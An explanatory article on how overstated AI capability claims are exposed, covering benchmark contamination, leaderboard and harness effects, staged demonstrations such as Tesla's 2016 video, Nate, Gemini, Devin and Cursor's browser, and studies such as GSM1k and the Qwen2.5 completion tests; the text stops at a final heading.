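# How overstated AI capability claims have been exposed, and by whom

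## What counts as a capability claim and how it can be overstated

A capability claim is a public statement, score or demonstration by a developer about what its AI system can do. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it cited a score that put one of them, Maverick, second on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous answers. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned to please voters, and the version people could download ranked 32nd, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported.

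Developers have commercial reasons to make such claims. Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that a top ranking can win a company customers and help it hire engineers. Many of the claims rest on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems, each with software tests that a correct repair must pass. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one benchmark or, as with Chatbot Arena, by users' votes.

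A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so every test also needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades the results, from the agent harness (other writers call it a scaffold), which lets the model use tools and work through a task in many steps. An agent's score therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

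### Six ways a claim can exceed its evidence

A staged demonstration shows a system at work under conditions that the audience cannot see. The footage may leave out failed attempts, speed up slow ones or hide a human operator. In a hypothetical case, genuine footage shows a robot folding ten shirts in a row while a person off camera steers its arms for eight of them. A demonstration has no scoring rule and often no stated number of attempts, so viewers have no result to recalculate. Anyone who doubts the claim has to try the product or find someone who was present.

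Benchmarks replace footage with numbers, and the numbers can partly measure memory. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without anyone intending it, since developers train on vast amounts of text from the web and many benchmarks are on the web too. Say that a model answers 90 of 100 published questions correctly, but only 60 of 100 new questions of the same difficulty. The missing 30 points are the part of the score that a user with fresh problems would never see. (In real checks "of the same difficulty" is the awkward part. If the new questions happen to be harder, an honest model will also drop.)

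The usual defence is a held-out set of test questions, which the benchmark's owner keeps from developers so that they cannot train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a family of puzzle benchmarks named ARC-AGI, has two such sets. The semi-private set is unpublished, but the foundation sends its questions to commercial models through their makers' interfaces when it tests them. It does not expose the private set even in this way. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), restricts state-of-the-art scores to these two sets. NIST, the US standards agency, has started a voluntary programme on the same principle, using blind data in a closed environment. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot inspect the questions for mistakes or rerun the test.

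A score can be inflated in a similar way even without a leak. A tester who keeps rewriting the model's instructions until the score stops rising has fitted them to the test questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, recommends adjusting settings on one set of questions and reporting results on another. It ranks failing to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

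Developers build many versions of a system, and they can also overstate a capability by announcing a valid score from a version other than the one on sale. In a hypothetical case, the laboratory's version scores 85% and the cheaper version that customers receive scores 70%. Anyone who has the released model and the test questions can discover this gap, often within days.

Choosing favourable settings gives a developer more room to overstate a capability, because no single setting is the right one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks itself, reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The computer on which the agent works also matters. Engineers at Anthropic ran one Claude model through Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line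 tasks, under six different allowances of computing resources. Success rates rose with the allowance, although the harness and tasks stayed the same.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer, not to train. Using more of it generally raises the score. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* gives an extreme example from late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the semi-private set of the first ARC-AGI benchmark at an estimated $200 a task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 a task. A buyer who sees only the higher score learns little about how the system will perform on an ordinary budget.

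The number of attempts changes what a score means as well as its size. A single-attempt score, written pass@1 or @1, is the share of tasks solved with one answer each. A consensus score, written cons@64 for 64 answers, counts a task as solved if the most common of the 64 answers is right. And pass@64 counts a task as solved if any of the 64 is right. Imagine a benchmark on which a model behaves in two ways:

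- On half of the questions it gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters its errors over many different wrong answers.
- On the other half it gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time.

The model's single-attempt score (pass@1) is 30%. Its consensus score (cons@64) is about 50%, because a vote among 64 answers gives the right answer to nearly every question in one half and almost none in the other. Its pass@64 is nearly 100%. A chart that compares one company's cons@64 with another's pass@1 could therefore show 50% against 30% for two equally good models.

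All of these measures are legitimate. A programmer with good software tests can generate many candidate repairs and keep the one that passes, so pass@k (the general form, for k attempts) is a useful measure there. Someone with a legal question has no such test and can at best choose the most common answer. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. A system that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time, which matters to a business whose customers expect the same service every day.

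Publication of only the best of many results exploits chance. Any measured score contains some random error, and a developer who runs many tests and reports the highest reports its luck along with its skill. If N versions have measured scores s₁ to s_N, each with the same expected value, then

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k]

for any single version k, as long as N is at least 2 and the scores vary independently. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model on a leaderboard where random error has a standard deviation of 10 points. With normally distributed errors, the best copy will on average land about 15 points above the model's true level. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried a small version of this on Chatbot Arena. They entered two identical copies of one model, which received scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between.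 Their uncertainty ranges overlapped, as one would expect of identical copies, but a developer free to withdraw the lower score would have gained 17 points for nothing.

In the last kind of overstatement, the test is sound but the result is described wrongly. For example, a model might answer 80% of the multiple-choice questions in a medical examination correctly, and its maker might announce that it diagnoses 80% of patients correctly. Unlike a patient, an examination supplies the relevant facts and a short list of options. In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators to define in advance exactly what they mean to measure, partly because the definition limits the claims that the result can support. Catching a wrong description tends to require someone who knows the subject, in this case a physician, more than someone who knows AI.

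### Overstatement and lying

Most of the six kinds of overstatement can occur without a false statement, as the Llama 4 case shows. Meta's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, attributed the Chatbot Arena score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". It criticises the lack of any notice that the result did not apply to the freely available model. A careful reader of the announcement could have suspected this, but most readers would have concluded that the model they were about to download was second in the world.

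A score can be correct under its stated conditions and still mislead about the product. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", as Forlini reported. That disclosure is honest, but headline scores reach more people than disclaimers do. A checker can show that a claim is overstated by comparing it with the evidence, but showing that it is a lie also requires establishing what somebody at the company knew, which outsiders can rarely do.

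Overstatement is also harder to judge because the rules for evaluating AI are unsettled. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge, and the draft guidance it introduced is voluntary. ARC Prize's policy for its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows why one rule might not be enough. ARC Prize may report one result with a minimal Standard harness that treats all developers alike, and another with a Provider Adapter harness that uses the developer's own features for managing the model's context. The Standard harness suits comparisons between models, while the Provider Adapter harness comes closer to showing what a model can do with software built for it. A developer could arguably justify quoting only the Provider Adapter result, provided that it names the harness.

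A small discrepancy between benchmark scores does not prove that anyone was dishonest. When Epoch AI varied the instructions and sampling settings for one OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so that spread was not statistically significant. A simple calculation gives a margin of about six points either way from chance alone, assuming a true accuracy of 77%. Epoch AI also found that the scores developers report on this benchmark match those from independent runs.

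### Who checks, and what a check takes

An announcement seldom includes evidence against its own claims. Someone checking those claims needs some mix of access to the model, the test questions, money, legal power and inside knowledge, and hardly anyone has all of them.

Rival developers have the money and staff to test a competitor's released model, and can usually buy access to it. But they cannot see the competitor's internal records, and readers have reason to discount findings that help the finder's own business. Most of the team behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Chatbot Arena. That position also helped Singh and colleagues, who learned of other companies' private tests while asking the organisers why one of their own models appeared in so few comparisons.

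Benchmark and leaderboard owners hold the unpublished questions or the full record of votes. LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, answered the doubts about Llama 4 by releasing more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons and then testing the standard version. To publish a verified score on launch day, owners still need developers to give them access to the model before its release.

Independent testers, such as university researchers, institutes and hobbyists, run their own tests and do not sell competing models, although their funding may still tie them to a developer. They need access, questions and money, and they cannot use a held-out question set unless its owner runs the test for them. Cost also limits how much they can test. Epoch AI notes that testers usually run GPQA-Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results, but because of the cost it did only four runs for its own comparison of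 services that host models. One of those services, OpenRouter, paid for part of the experiment. Epoch AI also found that some hosting services cut answers short or returned empty ones, which lowered models' scores for reasons unrelated to their ability. A poor result from an independent tester therefore justifies a second test before an accusation.

Journalists can investigate a capability claim without access to the model or the test questions. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's Astra announcement and found that several scores had changed within hours of publication, some in Astra's favour and some in its rivals'. A reporter needs documents, people willing to talk and enough technical help to tell a correction from a manipulation.

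Courts and regulators can order a company to produce its test records and can question its staff under oath, but only where a law applies, such as a ban on misleading investors or consumers. They are slow for a field in which a model may be obsolete within months, and they need experts who can interpret the records.

Insiders know which version of a model the company submitted for testing and which results it discarded. They are especially valuable when a developer has published the best of many results, because the others may exist nowhere outside the company. After Meta denied reports of artificially boosted scores, Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, said the company had "fudged" the Llama 4 results. Speaking up can end an insider's career, and without documents an outsider has little way to verify the account.

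## Staged product demonstrations, 2016 to 2026

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X that appeared to drive itself from a house in Menlo Park, California, to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. According to the tagline, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that the car had needed "no human input at all" and had found its own parking space. Most viewers would have concluded that Tesla's customers already had such a car or soon would.

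The New York Times published the first account of the filming in 2021, citing anonymous sources. It reported that Tesla's engineers had mapped the route in advance and that a car had crashed during the shoot. Stronger evidence came from a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018. The lawyer for Huang's wife questioned Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, in a deposition (sworn testimony given before trial). Jin (2023) reported on the transcript for Reuters in *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*.

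Elluswamy testified that his team had made the video at Musk's request, using 3D mapping on a route it had chosen beforehand. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and the car hit a fence in Tesla's car park when the team tried to show it parking with no driver. When the lawyer asked whether the video showed what Autopilot could do in a production car at the time, Elluswamy said it did not.

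He had little reason to invent details that embarrassed his own employer, and his testimony matches the anonymous accounts of the map and the crash. But in Jin's account, he did not describe anyone secretly steering during the footage Tesla released. The film may well show a car driving itself, though the car used a map prepared for the occasion and had failed in earlier attempts that viewers never saw.

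Elluswamy defended the video by saying it portrayed "what was possible to build into the system". A film of a prototype can honestly show what is possible if a caption identifies it as a prototype. Tesla stated in the video's tagline, in the present tense, that the car was driving itself, and the lawyer, Andrew McDevitt, objected to the lack of "any disclaimer or asterisk". Tesla and Musk did not answer Reuters' request for comment. In January 2023 Tesla's website still carried the video, along with a statement that its driver-assistance features "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

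An owner in 2016 could have discovered that an ordinary Tesla did not stop by itself at a red light. That would have revealed that the car lacked an ability shown in the film, but not that Tesla had mapped the route in advance or that a test car had hit a fence.

### Nate's hidden workers

Customers of Nate, a shopping app, could not easily have made even that comparison. The company promised to complete a purchase on any shopping website after a single tap, with AI choosing the size and filling in the billing and delivery details. The customer's order would still arrive if a person in a call centre did this instead.

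In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced an indictment of Albert Saniger, who founded Nate in about 2018 (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Saniger had told investors that Nate's app worked "without human intervention", except in edge cases where the AI failed. Prosecutors allege that he knew the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and used hundreds of contractors in the Philippines to complete purchases by hand. They acknowledge that he acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but say it could never complete purchases consistently. These are allegations, and Saniger is presumed innocent unless convicted.

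Outsiders had little to go on because Saniger allegedly concealed Nate's automation rate. Prosecutors say he restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it and called the figures a trade secret. CBS News's report on the case adds that he allegedly pitched investors a product capable of 10,000 transactions a day, and that Nate set up another call centre after a deadly storm struck the Philippines in October 2021. Several venture capital firms questioned Saniger before investing and still put in more than $40 million.

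Journalists published doubts about Nate's technology before prosecutors charged its founder. Morris reported in The Information that the company had exaggerated its technology to potential investors (*Coatue-Backed Shopping Startup Lays Off 20% of Staff After Exaggerating Tech Capabilities*). A 2022 investigation uncovered Nate's use of human workers, according to Gánem (2025) in *Nate App Founder Charged With Fraud for Faking AI Use*. BitPinas' *US DOJ Says "AI" Shopping App Was Run by Humans* reports that Nate sold its assets in January 2023, before the indictment, and that its investors lost almost everything.

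The charges are securities fraud and wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, filed a parallel civil complaint. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* also alleges that Nate completed fewer transactions successfully than Saniger told investors. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025) presents the two actions as a warning to companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. Both cases rest on what Saniger told investors, so a securities prosecutor would have a much weaker case against a developer that made the same claims without using them to raise money.

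### Google's Gemini video

The public learned without a lawsuit how Google made its "hands-on" video of Gemini, then its new AI model. In the video, posted on 6 December 2023, a person draws, holds up objects and plays with cups while chatting aloud with an AI that seems to be watching. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

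Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Google about its Gemini video, and the company told her it had filmed the footage first, then prompted the model with still frames and typed text. KSL's *Is Google's Gemini AI sizzle reel a little too good to be true?* quotes her explaining that the voice in the video was reading out prompts people had written for Gemini.

Google had disclosed some of this in the video's description, where it said that "latency has been reduced" and that Gemini's outputs had been shortened. A viewer who read the description would still have believed that the model was listening and watching. Google gave a fuller explanation in a blog post published at the same time. Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of the Gemini project, pointed readers to the post on 7 December, as Android Authority reported.

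Four days later Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its Bard chatbot, defended the video at a conference held by Fortune (2023). "The video is completely real," she said, and so were all the prompts and responses. (She also talked up Gemini's benchmark results, though Google's chart of them ran into a separate dispute over test settings.)

Hsiao may have been right about the responses, but the dispute was mainly about the input. Someone who picks out a frame and types a question about it has already done part of the model's task, since following a live conversation includes noticing which moment matters. Assembly's *Google faces backlash for fabricating AI interactivity* also describes the video as an edited series of successful responses, which gave viewers no idea how often Gemini had failed. The blog post was a real disclosure and made the exposure quick and easy, but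 most of the audience wouldn't look there.

### Devin and the Upwork job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition launched Devin as "the first AI software engineer", just as it announced $21 million in new funding. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* quotes Cognition's claim that Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork", a website where clients hire freelancers. Cognition published a video of one such job, so other programmers could compare Devin's work with what the client had asked for.

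Carl Brown did this about a month later on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. He had worked as a developer for more than 37 years, according to freeCodeCamp's *The ultimate dev skill is integration testing*. He concluded that Devin had not completed the advertised task and had generated errors in its own code, as TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* recounts. He also did the job himself in 36 minutes, whereas Devin had spent six hours on it and failed, according to ITPro's *The world's first AI software engineer isn't living up to expectations*.

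Brown timed a single job himself, which is not a controlled experiment, and a YouTube channel benefits from a dramatic debunking. But his main finding doesn't depend on the timing. Another programmer could confirm or dispute it by comparing the client's request with Devin's output. People without that training had to rely on someone else's judgment. In *First AI software engineer creators are accused of lying*, 80 Level's reporter admitted to not being a software engineer and referred readers to the sources for the technical details.

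Broader tests became possible in December 2024, when Cognition put Devin on general sale. An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI tried it on ten tasks from the company's chat application. In *Testing Devin* (2024) the engineer reported one complete success, on the simplest task, and one partial success, at a cost of $212. The following month the research laboratory Answer.AI published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), about a trial that included new projects, research and changes to existing code. Of 20 tasks, Devin succeeded at three and failed at 14, with three inconclusive. The testers were most frustrated by the time they spent trying to rescue failing attempts.

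TweakTown's headline figure of 85% counts the three inconclusive tasks as failures. The rate of clear failure was 70%. Both trials were small, and neither used a random sample of programming work, but the users chose the tasks and reported failures as well as successes.

Some of the people Devin had disappointed later found it useful. The Liquid AI engineer's *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares it to having three to five interns per engineer and judges $500 a month a good investment, but warns that it still fails when tasks become slightly more complex. In a later review of its own product, Cognition rated Devin "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution", a more modest description than the one at launch. The company also reported that hundreds of thousands of Devin's changes had gone into codebases, but one can't calculate a success rate from that total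 without knowing how many changes Devin attempted.

### Cursor's web browser

On 14 January 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, published a blog post about running hundreds of AI agents on a single project. The company wrote that in close to a week the agents had written over a million lines of code for a web browser built from scratch. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor," in a post that Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* quotes. He put the code at more than three million lines, a count that included third-party code and test files, according to R&D World. He also called the rendering engine, the part that turns a page's code into a picture, "from-scratch", but added that the browser only "kind of works" and was far from matching Chrome's engine. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of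 AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reported for Fortune that the post drew over 6 million views.

Cursor had also published the code, and within two days a programmer tried to compile it into a program that runs. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly. Cursor had supplied no build instructions and no version it knew to work. embedding-shapes conceded that Cursor's blog post never explicitly called the browser functional, but Truell had gone further, writing that simple websites rendered quickly and largely correctly.

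Wilson Lin, the Cursor engineer behind the project, later told Simon Willison in an interview that the system let agents commit code with small errors so that thousands of agents could work without waiting for one another (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*). The agents had made nearly 30,000 commits, at a peak rate of thousands an hour. A run of 100 broken commits might therefore cover only a few minutes, and is weak evidence about whether the code had ever worked. However, Lin also said that agents usually fixed such errors within a few commits, which is hard to reconcile with 100 broken ones in a row. In any case, the version that Cursor invited the public to explore did not compile.

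Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News disputed the claim that AI agents had built the browser "from scratch". A commenter named nindalf pointed to outside libraries in the project's published list of components. Two of them, which read the HTML and CSS code of web pages, came from Servo, an existing browser engine that Mozilla started. Another commenter, pavlov, called the whole result a non-functional wrapper for Servo. Others in the thread pointed out that this was an overstatement, because the agents had written substantial parts of the layout and drawing code. The developer of Taffy, a library that arranges elements on a page, confirmed that the browser used his code for two modern layout methods but thought the older methods looked custom-made.

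Lin defended the project in the thread and later conceded part of the point to Willison. The agents had chosen almost all of the libraries themselves, and he thought they should perhaps have written some of that code themselves, but he had never told them how much outside code they could use. According to R&D World, Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain the Servo browser engine, agreed that the agents had done more than connect existing libraries but thought the design could never support a real browser engine.

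Truell had also listed a custom engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Commenters who compiled the browser found that it ran no JavaScript, and Lin confirmed that the agents had disabled JavaScript while they worked on the engine. Code for the engine existed, but a reader of Truell's post would have expected the browser to use it.

Cursor added build instructions for the browser within days. Willison (2026) followed them in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Willison found the result very impressive. He had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and was surprised to see one so soon. Cursor's Jonas Nelle told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

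The critic, embedding-shapes, then used a single agent to build a basic browser in three days, with 20,000 lines of code, according to a later post by Willison (2026). Although this weakened Cursor's case for using a huge swarm of agents, it was further evidence that AI could help build a browser. In response, Willison raised his prediction for 2029 to a production-quality browser.

### What outsiders could check

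These demonstrations differed more in where the evidence was than in how misleading they were. Cursor's code was public, and the first detailed criticism appeared after two days. Brown needed only Devin's video and a programmer's knowledge, and he published within about a month. Only people inside Tesla knew about the map and failed runs, so the first press account appeared after about five years and the sworn confirmation after more than six. At Nate, the crucial number was on a restricted dashboard, and the criminal charges came about six years after Saniger allegedly began to mislead investors.

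This gives companies an incentive to withhold the code behind their demonstrations. If Cursor had released only its screenshots, nobody could have counted the compiler errors or found the borrowed libraries, and the company would probably have faced less criticism.

Courts became involved in the Tesla and Nate cases only after Huang had died and Nate's investors had lost their money. The Tesla lawsuit concerned responsibility for the crash, and the testimony emerged because a lawyer thought the film was relevant. Without the crash and the lawsuit, the public might still have only the anonymous accounts.

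Cursor's central claim was that the agents had worked for a week without human help. A commenter in pavlov's thread asked Lin to explain how much people had steered them. Lin told Willison that nobody could redirect the system once it was running, only stop it. The published code cannot confirm that. Outsiders would need the logs from Cursor's own machines to check it.

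## The first contamination findings, 2023 to 2025

Few developers publish their training data, so anyone who suspects contamination has to look for traces of it in a model's answers. Between 2023 and 2025 researchers did this in three ways. They compared a model's answers to old and new questions, wrote a fresh version of a familiar test, or gave a model the start of a question and let it write the rest. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but the methods apply to any model.

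### Splitting the questions by date

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it heavily emphasized the model's results on professional and academic exams. It also reported a score on problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. The programmer Horace He pointed out on Twitter that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The model's training data ended in September 2021.

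If GPT-4 could solve ten of the twenty problems and their age made no difference, the chance that all ten would be old ones is 1 in 184,756, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. But the recent problems might have been harder. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reported that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. They didn't say how many problems they tried, but it's hard to see why contest organisers would have made their easy problems so much harder within a week.

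Narayanan and Kapoor also gave GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem, and it produced a link to the contest where the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the problem must have been in its training data. The link shows that GPT-4 had memorized where the problem came from, but not necessarily a working solution.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) applied the date split to Codeforces and to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The models' success rates were related to a problem's release date and also to its popularity on GitHub, where programmers share code. Contamination would explain both, since a popular problem has more copies of its solution online for a developer to collect. (Popular problems may also be easier, so the second link is weaker evidence than the first.)

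This did not overturn OpenAI's published Codeforces score, because OpenAI had used recent problems and GPT-4 had done very badly on them. The discovery mattered because most of OpenAI's other exams were publicly available, and Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort those questions by date. OpenAI had checked for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character fragments of each question. As AI Snake Oil pointed out, that search would miss a copy of the question with the names and numbers changed. GPT-4's other exam scores might have been inflated, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell by how much.

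Narayanan and Kapoor had something to gain from a debunking, since their newsletter specialises in criticising exaggerated claims about AI. However, anyone with access to GPT-4 could repeat their test, and they volunteered facts that helped OpenAI's case, including that its bar exam questions were probably new.

### Writing a fresh twin of the test

When questions have no useful dates, a researcher can write new ones to the same specification. Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By April 2024 the best models were scoring over 95% on GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) described the new test, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* and reported how dozens of models scored on both tests.

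All of them worked at Scale AI, which sells training and evaluation data to AI developers. The company stood to gain from evidence that public tests had leaked, because such evidence makes privately written tests more valuable. Some of the developers whose models it tested were also potential customers.

Scale's annotators each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Reviewers checked the wording, and other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. Scale discarded any problem on which the two answers differed, about a third of the original 2,108. Scale then chose a final set whose answers matched those in GSM8K in size, because large numbers are harder for language models.

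To check that the new problems were as hard as the old ones, Scale showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to pick out the new one. They succeeded 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Under time pressure, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested two models whose training data was older than GSM8K and found almost no difference between their scores on old and new problems, but these models solved so few of either kind (2% and 6%) that a difference would have been hard to detect.

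In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, the largest drop was 13 points. A specialised maths model built on one from the French company Mistral scored 74.5% on GSM8K but 61.1% on GSM1k. In the November 2024 version, the largest drop was 8 points, for a small model named Yi-6B-Chat. By then Scale had reduced the test from 1,250 problems to 1,205 and raised the answer limit from 256 tokens (word fragments) to 1,000. The old limit may have cut some calculations short and lowered scores for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

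The worked examples in the instructions also affected the size of the drop. Scale's standard instructions included five from GSM8K. In the first version, when Zhang and colleagues used examples from elsewhere, the drop for Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B shrank from 9.2 points to 1.9. They suspected that GSM8K examples lead a model to recall more of GSM8K. That may be right, but it means the size of a drop isn't a fixed property of the model.

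Leading models' scores barely dropped. In the first version, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better on the new problems, and Gemini 1.5 lost less than two points. Their makers might have removed the test from their training data more carefully, or the models might have seen some GSM8K problems but been good enough at school maths to solve new ones anyway. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model showed no drop while its smaller ones did, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for only one of its models.

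Even the models whose scores dropped most had learned some mathematics. In the paper's first version, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini scored almost 10 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, so its GSM8K score overstated its ability, but it still solved 68% of the new problems.

To find out whether leaked questions had caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured how likely each model was to generate the GSM8K questions word for word. For a question of c characters, split into tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, they calculated

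(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The term inside the sum is the logarithm of the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. A high value suggests that the text is familiar to the model. Scores tended to drop more for models with higher values, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops had a fairly low value. The Llemma models, whose training data is public and contains a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop.

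Contamination was therefore "not the full story", as Zhang and colleagues put it. A developer can collect practice material that resembles a test, or build several versions of a model and keep the one with the best benchmark score. Either would raise scores on the old test more than on the new one, even if no questions had leaked. Many benchmarks come with practice problems that developers are allowed to use, and OpenAI trained o3 on the public ones from ARC-AGI. A newly written version of a test can show how much of a model's score holds up on new questions, but it can't show what produced the rest.

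Scale kept GSM1k secret and promised to release it by the end of 2025 or once three unrelated open models reached 95% accuracy on it. Until then, outsiders had only the evaluation code and 50 sample problems, and had to trust Scale for the rest.

### Asking the model to finish the question

Testers can check more directly whether a model has memorised published questions, without writing new ones. They delete the end of a question and ask the model to continue the text. Many endings would make sense, so a model that repeatedly produces the exact original wording has almost certainly seen it before.

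In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from Fudan University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the University of California, Davis, tested whether Qwen2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba could complete benchmark questions from their opening words. One example came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The full question asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, but the prompt was only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". A Qwen2.5 model completed the question exactly and gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 made up a different question and answered it incorrectly.

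They then gave the models the first 60% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the family's small maths model, reproduced the exact ending of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, while Llama 3.1 managed 3.8%. The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, which researchers updated in May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, neither model reproduced any endings.

Llama's results are needed to judge Qwen's, because some endings are guessable. With 80% of each problem visible, even Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500 exactly. Guessing cannot account for the rest of Qwen's lead, nor can its greater skill at mathematics, since it completed none of the new problems from the 60% prompts. It also completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and none from the 2025 edition. (Each edition has only 30 problems, so this amounts to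 six against zero.)

The leak may have been accidental, since GitHub holds copies of benchmark problems with their official solutions, as Wu and colleagues note. The programming problems in SWE-bench Verified later turned up in the training data of leading models too. A completion test can't distinguish an accident from cheating. It also can't rule out contamination, because a model trained on a reworded question may be unable to reproduce the original but still have memorized the answer.

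#### The papers that relied on Qwen

The leak mattered beyond Alibaba's own scores because Qwen2.5 had become popular for research on reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones, which makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Wu and colleagues cite eleven papers that reported gains for Qwen2.5 with few or no correct answers to learn from. Some used a handful of examples, and others rewarded the model for being confident or for agreeing with itself. Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised Qwen's scores. The same methods did little for Llama.

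Wu and colleagues reproduced the random-reward result on MATH-500, then tried random rewards on problems Qwen could not have seen. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from random numbers. When they trained the model on these problems with correct rewards, it improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

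They also suggested how random rewards could work on a leaked test. The training method lets a token's probability move about 20% either way in one update before it intervenes. If a token starts at 50%, the band runs from 40% to 60%, and random rewards have little net effect within it. If it starts at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which no probability can reach. Training can then correct the probability only upwards, so random rewards strengthen tokens that were already very likely, which on MATH-500 were often part of a memorised answer.

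The untrained Qwen models did much worse when the tester put the question in the usual chat format, so part of the gain during training came from the models getting used to that format. After training, the maths model did about as well as it would have done before training without the chat format.

Shao and colleagues had instead attributed the effect to random rewards bringing out a useful habit of Qwen's, such as writing code while it reasons. Wu and colleagues say their results rule out Qwen's mathematical ability as the cause and point to contamination. That seems too strong. Long arithmetic differs from competition maths, so a habit that helps with one might not help with the other. Wu and colleagues also had to switch from all-or-nothing rewards to partial credit to make the training work.

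The earlier papers' gains for Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 are therefore no longer good evidence that their training methods improve reasoning. Some of those methods may still work, and Wu and colleagues did not retest them all. They recommend repeating such experiments on new problems and with other families of models. One of them, Songyang Zhang, is probably the LiveMathBench author of the same name, which would give them a small stake in that advice. But the random arithmetic problems don't depend on LiveMathBench, and anyone can run the completion test because Qwen2.5 is free to download.

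### GPT-4's place among the lawyers

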